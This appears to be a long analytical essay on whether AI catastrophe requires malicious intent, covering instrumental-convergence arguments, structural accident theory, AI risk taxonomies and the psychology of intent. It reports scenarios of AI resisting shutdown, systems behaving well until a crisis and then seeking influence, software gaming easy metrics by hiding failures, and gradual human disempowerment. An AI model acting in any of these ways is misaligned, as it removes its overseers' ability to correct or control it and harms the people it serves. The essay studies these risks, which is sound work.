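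The machines LeCun wants to build would have a model of the world and search for a sequence of actions that leads to a given target state. He says that a pure language model does no such search. His design is therefore closer to Russell's robot than a pure language model is, and its safety would depend heavily on the objective. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he proposes to build guardrails into these systems and compares their risk to that of aeroplanes. That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because early jetliners lost wings, as LeCun pointed out in 2019, and engineers could learn from those failures because each one destroyed a single plane.

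Bengio has become optimistic, and told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people could build AI systems without hidden goals. His organisation, LawZero, is researching what he calls Scientist AI, which would give truthful answers about the world and have no goals of its own. Zador and LeCun thought machines lack drives by default, while Bengio treats the absence of goals as something engineers have to work for.

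### Gallow on random desires

Philosophers have questioned the more general claim that machines with almost any goal would seek power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants, for the sake of argument, that she has desires drawn at random from all possible desires. He argues that she is not likely to pursue something just because it would be useful to have. For example, being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

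He proves that, for any two options, random desires are just as likely to favour one as the other. In the coffee example, disabling the person makes the coffee more likely to arrive, but half of all robots with random desires would prefer that it not arrive. This result doesn't affect Russell's example, because his robot wants coffee by definition, but it is a problem for attempts to predict a machine's behaviour without knowing anything about its goals.

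When Sia has more than two options, some biases do appear, including one towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act is the average of how much she wants each possible outcome, weighted by probability, and averages tend to be less extreme than single values. Suppose her desires for individual outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The value of an act with one certain outcome has the same standard deviation, but the value of a coin toss between two outcomes has a standard deviation of only about 0.71. The certain act is therefore more likely to be her best option, and also more likely to be her worst.

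Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires in many simple decisions, and towards choices that allow more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for any of nine others, the chance that today's is her favourite is only one in ten, so she will probably wait. This resembles the result that Turner and his co-authors proved about keeping options open. But Gallow denies that such a bias amounts to seeking power, or even survival. He imagines a game in which the safe option ends Sia's choices, while a round of Russian roulette gives her another choice if she survives. Other things being equal, the bias makes her more likely to choose the roulette.

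An agent can be more likely to do one thing than another and still be unlikely to do it. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but few would say either. Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support the claim that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence. He considers the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals.

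### Thorstad on catastrophic goals

Thorstad accepts that power would help many agents achieve their goals. He objects mainly to the further claim that many agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He finds money useful and hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. A machine could also have goals that compete with seeking power.

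A common answer is that a misaligned machine would have no such scruples. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A machine that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. He accepts that training may produce somewhat wrong goals but says nobody has shown that it would produce catastrophically wrong ones. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, as the machine in Russell's example does. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models don't take instructions as literally as Russell's imaginary system. It is weaker evidence about how a much more capable system would act, since a system can give the right answer without acting on it.

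Thorstad also doubts that the power-seeking theorems predict behaviour, because they count the ways of reassigning rewards among outcomes. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would mean that most reassignments favour a crime, but it wouldn't make him more likely to commit one.

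He also imagines designers replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that a machine can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. By the logic of the theorems, most reward functions would favour going there because it offers so many options. If so, designers have an easy way to make machines harmless. But if a clever machine would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, including its behaviour towards shutdown.

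### Replies to the philosophers

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) answers Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a larger range of outcomes, or of probabilities for those outcomes. He proves that, under some precise versions of this definition, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position.

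But many positions can't be ranked in this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving equal chances of the other three. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, because there it can be certain of avoiding that outcome, while the second leaves a 1/6 chance of it. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. Predicting which position an agent will choose therefore requires some knowledge of its goals.

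The ranking is much clearer for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position could serve an agent's goals better. Tarsney therefore expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents that have a good chance of getting it, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. In a world of many rivals, where nobody can hope for that much power, instrumental convergence may predict little. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should be more than enough to worry people. He doesn't defend the assumption that real machines would have anything like random goals.

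Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the critics. They point out that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, because it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

Gallow and Thorstad weaken the claim that catastrophe is the default much more than the claim that an indifferent goal could cause one. Neither argues that a machine would need anger, ambition or an evolved instinct to do harm. Their objections concern how likely people are to build machines with dangerous goals, which theorems about random goals can't establish.

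### A survey of AI experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Of these experts, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives, 51% that self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, and 35% that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly.

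The results are only a rough guide to expert opinion. Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates a response rate of 10%, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. The wording of the statement about drives is also a problem, because someone convinced by Russell's argument might reject it. In that argument, the coffee robot resists shutdown without any drive emerging.

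Many respondents knew little about instrumental convergence. Field's abstract states that only 21% "had heard of" it, but the survey's table puts 63% under "Never heard/Only heard", so 37% knew at least a little about it. The 21% seems to be the share who knew it well or fairly well. Respondents familiar with the concept were less likely to expect AIs to remain tools without goals (29% against 41%). Unfamiliarity with the research may explain some scepticism, as Field suggests, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it.

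## The view that disasters need no one who aims at them

The dispute over machines' drives is about what a single very capable agent would want. Researchers who study accidents, poverty and institutions have described disasters caused by the way the participants' actions combine. Each participant does something fairly ordinary, and nobody wants the disaster or works towards it.

### Accidents in complex systems

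On March 28, 1979, part of the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident began when the pumps sending water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve then opened to let out pressure and stuck open, so cooling water drained away. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the relief valve, so the valve appeared to have closed. The operators took a high reading on a gauge to mean that the reactor held too much water, and they cut back the emergency supply.

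The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), built a theory on this case. He called a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and can't easily see. He called it tightly coupled if trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can contain it. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in fairly predictable ways. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone else can teach an absent teacher's class and a dean can usually take back a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that such a system will eventually have a serious accident however careful its staff are. In a passage that *Perrow's `System Accidents'* quotes, he calls this a "normal accident" because the system's own characteristics produce it, not because it happens often.

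More precautions may not solve the problem, because they add complexity. Princeton University Press's description of *Normal Accidents* cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. According to a *Book Review* of Perrow's work, managers also face a dilemma, because operators need the freedom to respond quickly to surprises, but a system whose parts all affect one another needs central control.

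Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, and the theory explains some deadlier accidents less well. Perrow later blamed Chernobyl and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, largely on managers who had not tried very hard. His claim that accidents are inevitable is also difficult to test, since a plant that has run safely for forty years could still have one tomorrow. But even if accidents are avoidable, they can happen without anyone intending harm. The operators at Three Mile Island contributed to the meltdown while trying to protect the reactor.

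### Harm when everything works normally

The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung was interested in harm that, unlike an accident, occurs while a system is running normally. *Structural Violence* (Fischer, 2015) describes how Galtung came to the idea in 1969, while sitting on a flat roof in the Indian city of Varanasi. He was thinking about the people below who were homeless, hungry or dying with nobody to care for them. It struck him that this was as much violence as war was, although nobody was walking around with a gun.

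Galtung, in *Violence, Peace and Peace Research* (1969), defined violence as whatever causes the difference between what could have been and what is. His example is tuberculosis. A death from it in the eighteenth century was probably unavoidable, so it would not count as violence. Doctors can now cure most cases, yet the disease still kills more than a million people a year. A labourer may stop taking his pills and die because the clinic is a day's journey away and he loses wages whenever he goes. Under Galtung's definition, his death is violence even if no one meant to harm him.

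With this definition, Galtung deliberately rejected the usual, narrow view of violence as harm that one actor intentionally does to another, as GSDRC's *Violence, Peace and Peace Research* explains. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady criticised the broader usage in *Morality and Political Violence* (2008), and *Structural Violence*, a paper in a peace research journal, defends Galtung against each of his criticisms. A good practical reason to keep the narrow definition is that arrests can stop a massacre but not tuberculosis. The labourer is dead under either definition, though, so the dispute is only about how to classify such harm.

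The American philosopher Iris Marion Young described the mechanism in more detail in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). She imagined Sandy, a single mother of two whose landlord has sold her building to a developer. The flats she can afford are far from her job at a suburban shopping centre, so she spends her savings on a car. She then finds a small flat, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has. She and her children may become homeless. The people she deals with are mostly polite, and they all follow the usual rules. Young called this a structural injustice because many people, each acting lawfully and reasonably, have left Sandy and others in her position with no good options.

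### How writers on catastrophe sort dangers by intent

Writers on AI risk used to divide it into misuse, where a person deliberately uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this leaves out structure, meaning the situation and incentives that people face. Their example was Europe's railways in 1914. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as designed, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped to start and widen the First World War, though historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

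Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such a situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. The risk would stay about the same if one person behaved differently. Suppose twelve farmers share a river that carries 120 units of water, and the town downstream needs 20. If each farmer takes 10, the town gets nothing. If one farmer takes only 8, the town gets at most 2 units, and the other farmers may well take those too. The town gets enough only if at least ten farmers cut back to 8. The shortage can therefore persist even when some farmers try to end it, although no farmer could cause it alone and none is trying to.

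Tobias Baumann, who also co-wrote the essay on malevolent leaders, divides risks of suffering on an astronomical scale into three categories. In an agential risk, somebody wants to cause the suffering. In an incidental risk, the suffering is a by-product of something else, as in factory farming. A natural risk involves no intelligent agent; an example would be wild animals suffering on another planet.

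Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is about inventions that would probably devastate civilisation unless governments became much better at preventing it. He describes four cases:

- A cheap weapon lets small groups kill enormous numbers of people.
- A new technology gives powerful states a strong incentive to strike first.
- A great many people have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the small harms add up to devastation.
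- An experiment or invention turns out to have a disastrous effect that nobody foresaw.

To illustrate the case of many small harms, he imagines a planet whose climate is far more sensitive to greenhouse gases than ours. Drivers' combined emissions could end civilisation there, though no driver wants that or could prevent it by walking to work. Of the four cases, only the cheap weapon depends on people who want mass destruction.

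The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to write, divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society, and include lost jobs and a weakened capacity for independent judgement. The report puts loss of control over AI systems under malfunctions. It says a single risk can belong to several categories. For example, its section on manipulation is mainly about misuse, but also covers companion apps that make people dependent on them because developers have optimised them to hold users' attention.

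Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify large-scale harm from AI through a series of questions about whoever created the technology:

1. Is a unified group mainly accountable for it? If not, the type is diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the harm is "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk? If not, it is "worse than expected".
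4. Did they intend harm? If not, they showed wilful indifference, for instance by accepting pollution as a side effect of profit.
5. Were they acting for a state? The answer separates state weaponisation from criminal weaponisation.

Four of the six resulting types involve no intention to harm anyone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that these questions do not cover how many people, if any, help cause the catastrophe.

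Critch and Russell's example of diffused responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage. American regulators linked the start of the crash to one firm's large automated sale. Prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had moved prices by placing orders he planned to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. The crash fits into all five schemes, although most were designed for larger dangers and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers much more general systems.

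| Scheme | Where the crash fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Structure and misuse | Fast, competing algorithms made the market fragile, and Sarao abused it |
| Baumann | Incidental | Nobody seems to have wanted the losses for their own sake |
| Bostrom | Many small harms | Many traders each added a little to the instability |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | All three categories | A trader cheated, programs behaved unexpectedly, and their use was widespread |
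| Critch and Russell | Diffusion of responsibility | No single group had created the algorithms |

The schemes disagree because Baumann's depends on what somebody wanted, Critch and Russell's starts from who made the technology, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's is about what would have to change to prevent a repetition. People who see the crash as misuse will want to prosecute Sarao, while those who see it as structural will want exchanges to halt trading when prices fall too fast. The American authorities did both, which seems right, since another cheat could have come along.

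### Disasters among many AI systems

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that an AI catastrophe probably won't look like a powerful, malicious machine. He expects machine learning to be much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than goals that are not. A police force, for example, can count complaints more easily than it can measure safety. Software designed to reduce complaints may at first prevent crimes, but eventually it may reduce complaints further by hiding the force's failures and discouraging people from complaining. For a while people will notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems become more complicated, software will choose the measures too, and it will again pursue something easy to count. Christiano thinks people may never all agree, at any one moment, that things have gone wrong.

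In the second half of his essay, he suggests that training may produce systems that seek influence and behave well only until a crisis makes it safe to stop. This is less clearly a disaster without aims. It is closer to the argument about a single optimiser with an indifferent goal, except that it involves many systems.

Critch and Russell imagine a "production web". Companies adopt software to help managers, and it soon does most of the managers' work. Automated companies tend to deal with one another because they are faster, and those that keep human workers go out of business. In time, mines, builders, power companies and factories can meet all of each other's needs. Living standards rise at first. But the companies no longer need human workers or customers, and they gradually use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. By then people depend on them too heavily to shut them down easily.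 Critch and Russell compare this dependence to that of certain ants, which feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else and then have to protect the trees.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the most detailed argument of this kind. They think that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They believe a more important reason is that these institutions can't function without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has to avoid angering too many of them. For a state, the argument runs as follows:

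1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work. Firms that refuse to use it lose customers, and governments that refuse fall behind their rivals.
2. Most tax revenue now comes from AI companies, so the state loses much of its incentive to educate its citizens or keep them productive.
3. AI does much of the work of the police and the army. A government no longer depends on officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and it can predict and break up protests.
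4. AI also drafts laws and advises ministers. Elections continue, but voters and even politicians understand and control less of what the government does.
5. The state increasingly serves whatever keeps it rich and secure. In the worst case, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford basic necessities in a booming economy.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that although institutions might correct one another, influence between them can also do harm, as it did when tobacco companies used their wealth to sway governments and public attitudes. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. For instance, a government could tax AI companies and give everybody an income, but citizens would then rely for money on a state that no longer depended on them. None of this requires an AI to seek power, or even to disobey. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling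 for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional.

The closest existing evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such governments are less answerable to their people, but this is disputed. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that oil wealth had not generally made countries less democratic over time. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, though it already had strong institutions and still taxes its citizens heavily.

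A more basic uncertainty is how far people are treated well because they are needed. Governments pay pensions to people who will never work again, but pensioners vote, and workers expect to become pensioners. Farm animals cannot vote or go on strike, and human sympathy has led to only modest protection for them. The argument is therefore plausible, but it depends on a situation that no society has experienced. If it is correct, it weakens the claim that intentional harm will come to dominate as civilisation gains control of its surroundings, because people might not be the ones in control.

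### Whether someone always chose it

Many people distrust this way of talking because it can conceal decisions. Cigarette companies knew that their product killed people and spent decades denying it. Even the flash crash, a standard example of a disaster without a culprit, involved a man who was cheating. *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the LessWrong forum, similarly objects that the word "accident" can leave out negligence. In the comments, the AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, while still calling them accidents. He thinks "structural", rather than "accident", suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

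Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own example illustrates the problem, because the people involved chose to take a risk and hoped to benefit from it. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that frequent braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

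The engineers did not intend the death. It was a side effect, since their plan would have gone better if nobody had crossed the road, but people can be at fault for a disaster they did not aim at. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that any replacements for the engineers would have faced the same pressure. That is probably true, but it is a dangerous excuse, because every engineer on the team could have used it, and the car would have braked if enough of them had refused to give in to the pressure.

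Young combined these points better by distinguishing guilt, which belongs to people who have done something wrong, from a responsibility shared by everyone whose actions help to sustain an unjust process. Sandy's new landlord may be guilty of nothing and still have a duty to support changes in how the housing market works. A landlord who cheats his tenants has the same duty and is also guilty.

The objection is therefore strongest as a point about blame, because looking for culprits is often worthwhile and structural explanations can discourage it. It is less useful for predicting harm. A mayor who wants to know whether the river will run dry would learn more by counting the twelve farmers' pumps than by finding out that none of them dislikes the town.

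### Whether there would be time to correct it

Another reply is that people would notice a gradual disaster and stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios such as gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers. He says these scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that slows the process down. English textile workers, for example, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers later destroyed threshing machines. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and a Hollywood writers' strike that demanded limits on its use. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the United States, the European Union and China have very different institutions and will adopt AI at different speeds.

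This objection has some historical support. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase them down. Critch and Russell mention lead in food, which regulators now limit even though it does harm too slowly for any one diner to notice. But scientists have warned about carbon dioxide for even longer, and emissions have kept rising. Manufacturers could replace the refrigerator gases fairly cheaply, whereas almost the whole economy ran on coal, oil and gas, and the companies that sold them could afford to fight regulation. AI seems more likely to resemble fossil fuels in this respect.

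Kulveit and colleagues reply that people could see the problem and still fail to act together, because any country that gave up the benefits of AI might lose ground to countries that did not. Christiano makes the same point about states that "put on the brakes". Earlier protesters could also strike, refuse to serve or withhold taxes, but these methods work only while somebody needs their labour, service or money. The Luddites had that advantage and still didn't stop the power loom. A slow process leaves time to correct it only if people keep the means to do so, and in this scenario they would gradually lose them. That is a reason to act early, but it doesn't show that people would fail to act in time.

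Resistance could also cause a disaster. Jedlička expects that people who depend on the AI industry and people whom it has displaced may form hostile camps, and that the expectation of very powerful AI could set off a conflict before such AI exists. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers hear that a sound bank is about to fail and make it collapse by rushing to withdraw their savings, although they only wanted to keep their money safe.

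## How intent changes people's judgement of harm and danger

People tend to see the same damage as greater when someone caused it intentionally, an effect psychologists call harm magnification. For example, a town's loss of its water tends to seem greater when an enemy caused it than when a dozen farmers each pumped a little too much. Psychologists study the effect by describing the same damage to everyone in an experiment and varying the intent behind it, if any.

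### Adding up the damage

In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, Ames and Fiske (2013) asked 80 participants to rate, from 0 to 100, the harm a chief executive did to his employees by making a bad investment that reduced their profit-sharing pay. In one version of the story he made an honest mistake, while in the other he secretly hoped the loss would make them work harder. The employees suffered the same harm in both versions. They worried about their debts, postponed holidays and saw their credit ratings dip. According to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, the ratings were 39% higher among participants who thought he had caused the loss on purpose.

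Feelings of betrayal often make intended harm worse than bad luck, but they don't explain this result. As the Association for Psychological Science's *Budgets and Biases* points out, the employees in both versions know nothing about the investment or the motive behind it, so they can't feel betrayed.

In a second experiment, 55 participants estimated a total cost instead of giving a rating. They first read about a water shortage that had ruined farmers' crops. Some read that it hadn't rained, and others that a landowner had diverted the river to damage the crops. They all then saw the same seven costs, such as $80 for medical supplies, in quick succession on a screen. The costs added up to $2,862. The average estimate was $2,753 among people who had read about the drought and $5,120 among those who had read about the landowner.

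The gap remained when Ames and Fiske paid people to be accurate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports that it also remained when participants had a separate space for punitive damages, where they could fine the landowner without inflating the sum.

The water experiment compares harm caused by a landowner with harm caused by a drought, so participants might have inflated the total in response to any human involvement, intentional or not. (Scientific American describes the comparison as one between accidental and deliberate diversion, but both accounts from the Association for Psychological Science describe a drought.) The pay-cut study avoids this problem because the same man makes the same investment in both versions.

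Ames and Fiske think that people want to blame someone who causes harm intentionally, and that they exaggerate the damage to build a case against him. In their data, the wish to blame accounted statistically for the whole effect of intent on perceived harm. Thinking Slowly's *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), a post on a psychology blog, notes that this analysis was impossible for the drought, because nobody was responsible for the lack of rain. Such an analysis also can't show whether the wish to blame came before the higher estimate of damage, since people who think the damage is larger have more reason to blame.

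To measure people's motive to blame, Ames and Fiske (2015), in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, adapted methods from research on animals. After reading about an intended harm, participants more often chose to spend their time blaming, condemning and punishing the culprit, even when they could have done other appealing tasks. They also put more effort into blaming him and kept it up for longer. This is good evidence that people want to blame those who harm on purpose, but less direct evidence that this desire makes them overestimate the harm.

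Intent can also change how people see the victim. Scientific American describes an experiment by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania about Ann, a patient in a persistent vegetative state whose nurse cuts off her food supply. Participants who thought the nurse had done it intentionally credited Ann with more mental capacity than those who thought it was an accident.

### Judges and lawyers

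Courts in many countries try to separate the cost of repairing a loss from the punishment for causing it. If harm magnification affects legal professionals too, that separation is harder to make. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues (2020) tested 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 people without legal training. Participants read stories in which one character hurts another, deliberately or by accident, and rated the severity of the harm from 1 to 9. The range of injuries was the same in both kinds of story, but all three groups rated the intended harms as more severe.

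The judges and attorneys rated accidental harm as less severe than laypeople did and recommended less punishment for it. Gruesome descriptions made laypeople judge the acts as morally worse but had no such effect on the professionals. Baez and colleagues conclude that legal expertise can reduce some biases, which seems right for gruesome language. But the professionals rated intended harms about as severely as laypeople did, so the gap between their ratings of intended and accidental harm was wider than laypeople's. Their training may have taught them to forgive accidents rather than to measure injuries without regard to intent.

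Good intentions can make harm look smaller. *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* describes an experiment in which Black and White participants judged cases of cultural appropriation. On average, they rated the harm 4.49 when the person's intent was negative, 2.99 when they had no information about intent, and 2.32 when the intent was positive. This is weaker evidence that people misjudge harm than the inflated sums are, because part of the harm in such cases is the insult, which can depend on what the person meant.

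### Wrongness and punishment

People use intent differently depending on what they are judging. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two friends, Hal and Peter, who drink beer at a bar in Massachusetts, drive home drunk and lose control on icy roads. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine. Peter hits a girl playing in the snow and faces two and a half to fifteen years in prison. Their behaviour seems equally wrong, but few people would give them the same sentence.

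Cushman independently varied what a person wanted, what they believed would happen and what did happen. In one story, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner in a sculpture class is holding. She either wants to burn his hand or doesn't, she either believes the heat will reach it or doesn't, and his hand either gets burned or escapes because he happens to let go. Cushman wrote all eight combinations for each of eight settings. He asked 160 people how wrong the behaviour was and another 160 how much blame the person deserved. The table shows how much of the variation in average answers each factor explained.

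| Factor | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Believing the act would cause harm | 62% | 50% |
| Wanting the harm | 21% | 13% |
| Whether harm occurred | 3% | 22% |

The outcome of an act hardly affected how wrong people thought it was, but it affected how much they blamed the person who did it a good deal. In further experiments, judgements of permissibility followed the same pattern as judgements of wrongness, and judgements of punishment followed the pattern for blame.

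Belief also affected people's judgements far more than desire did. Cushman gives the example of serving a guest a cake, which is wrong if the host believes it is poisoned, even with no wish to hurt the guest, but not if the host merely hopes it is poisoned without believing so. Ordinary moral judgement therefore doesn't depend mainly on malice. By this standard, a farmer's decision to divert a river, knowing that the town will go thirsty, is wrong for most of the same reasons as the enemy's.

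Cushman argues that people use two separate processes to judge wrongdoing. In one, they start from an action and consider what the person believed and wanted. In the other, they start from a harmful result and look for whoever caused it. Suppose an enemy tries to cut off a town's water by damming a river, but the dam collapses. People would blame him for trying. Oddly, Cushman's evidence for the two processes suggests that they would blame him less if a drought then dried up the river anyway, even though he did exactly the same thing. They would trace the shortage to the drought and so partly excuse him.

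How severely people want to punish someone depends heavily on intent. In *When empathy leads to aggression*, participants gave deliberately hurting a person an average punishment score of about 55. They also wanted to punish deliberate aggression against an object more than accidentally hurting a person, with average scores of about 37 and 21.

### Harm as a means and as a side effect

Many people without philosophical training judge intended harm more harshly than harm caused as a side effect, as the doctrine of double effect does. Cushman and Young (2011) found that this distinction depends mainly on perceived intention, because people see harm used as a means as more intentional than harm that comes as a side effect. People also see this difference in cases that have nothing to do with morality, which suggests that it comes from how they understand action in general.

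Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron reported in 2002 that people prefer indirect harm, which arises as a by-product, to direct harm. Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, repeated part of their work with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans. In one case, a zookeeper has to stop a parasite that threatens 200 species. He can poison the animals it breeds in, which wipes out five species, or use the same poison on the parasite, which also wipes out five species as a by-product. In the other case, an official wants to stop a former alcoholic from getting the next available liver. He can lower the man's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20.

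Participants tended to think the direct option was worse, but the preference was modest. The overall effect size (d) was 0.46 to 0.47, meaning the average answer was a little under half a standard deviation from neutral. The original study found an effect of 0.70. Among the Americans alone, the effect was 0.36 for the zoo and 0.24 for the transplant.

The two cases also test slightly different things. The zookeeper who poisons the parasite doesn't need the other deaths to achieve anything, so they are a true side effect. But the official intends to deprive the same man of a liver whichever scores he changes. Anyone who thinks better of the official for raising the other scores is probably responding to how the plan looks, because his intention is the same either way.

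A preference for indirect harm can lead to more harm. Ziano and colleagues mention Catholic hospitals that would remove the womb of a pregnant woman whose life was in danger but would not perform an abortion. The foetus died either way, but removing the womb also made the woman infertile.

Intent seems to matter especially when an act hurts someone. In 2011 experiments by Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe, people judged accidentally poisoning a colleague's coffee much less wrong than doing it deliberately, but accidentally rinsing one's mouth with urine only slightly less wrong than doing that deliberately. Critics replied that the "impure" acts were also stranger and less serious, and usually affected only the person doing them. Sweetman and McManus (2026), in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, tested 234 people with better-matched pairs, such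 as breaking wind or pressing the buttons for all the floors just before leaving a crowded lift. Intent still affected judgements of the harmful acts more, but the gap was small. Much of the original contrast may therefore have come from the choice of examples.

### How harm changes judgements of intent

People also judge intent partly by whether the result is bad. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, described a company chairman who approves a profitable new programme. He knows it will also harm the environment, but says he doesn't care. In a second version, he knows the programme will help the environment and is equally indifferent. Knobe found that 82% of people said the chairman intentionally harmed the environment, but only 23% said he intentionally helped it.

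Liao, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Intensity of Caring About an Action's Side-Effect Mediates Attributions of Actor's Intentions*, gave 81 Chinese students both the harm and the help versions of the chairman story. This was a demanding test, because students who noticed the similarity could have made their two answers match. The asymmetry remained: 35.8% called the harm intentional and 8.6% called the help intentional. Most students, however, did not think the chairman intended the harm.

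Of the people who ranked the environment among the things they cared about most, 62.5% called the harm intentional, compared with 13.3% of those who ranked it lowest. In another experiment by Liao and colleagues, students judged side effects in areas that mattered to them a great deal or very little, from their own job prospects to relations between two companies. When they cared a lot, 32 out of 58 thought a bad side effect was intentional, but 4 out of 50 thought so of a good one. When they cared little, the proportions were nearly equal.

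These averages don't show how much people disagree. An earlier study that Liao and colleagues cite found that only about a third of adults show the asymmetry. Another third call both side effects intentional, and the rest call neither.

The asymmetry isn't necessarily a mistake. One explanation is that breaking a norm reveals more about a person than following one. A chairman who goes ahead knowing that he will damage the environment shows how little he cares about it. Going ahead when he knows he will help it reveals less, because he has no reason to stop even if he doesn't care. This would also explain why the effect appears when the side effect is breaking a Nazi law, which violates a norm but is hardly wrong. Knobe cautions that ordinary language is not a "court of final appeal" on what is truly intentional. The chairman may harm the environment "intentionally" in everyday speech without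 intending to harm it, like Anscombe's man at the pump.

Together, these findings suggest a possible loop. People who hear of a terrible result may be quicker to call it intentional, and thinking it was intentional may then lead them to judge the damage as even greater. The experiments tested each step separately, so the loop remains a conjecture. If it exists, it would help explain why people arguing publicly about a disaster so quickly look for someone who meant harm.

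### Expecting danger

People can overestimate the damage from a past shortage without expecting another one, so fear of future harm needs its own evidence. The best-known argument about this fear comes from the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert. In *If only gay sex caused global warming* (2006), he argues that human brains evolved to respond to threats with four features: they come from people who are plotting something, offend moral feelings, are close at hand and arrive suddenly. Global warming has none of these features, he says, and so alarms people less than terrorism does. He also compares anthrax, which killed almost nobody in a typical year, with influenza, which killed between 250,000 and 500,000 people a year. He thinks people worry more about anthrax because someone sends it on purpose.

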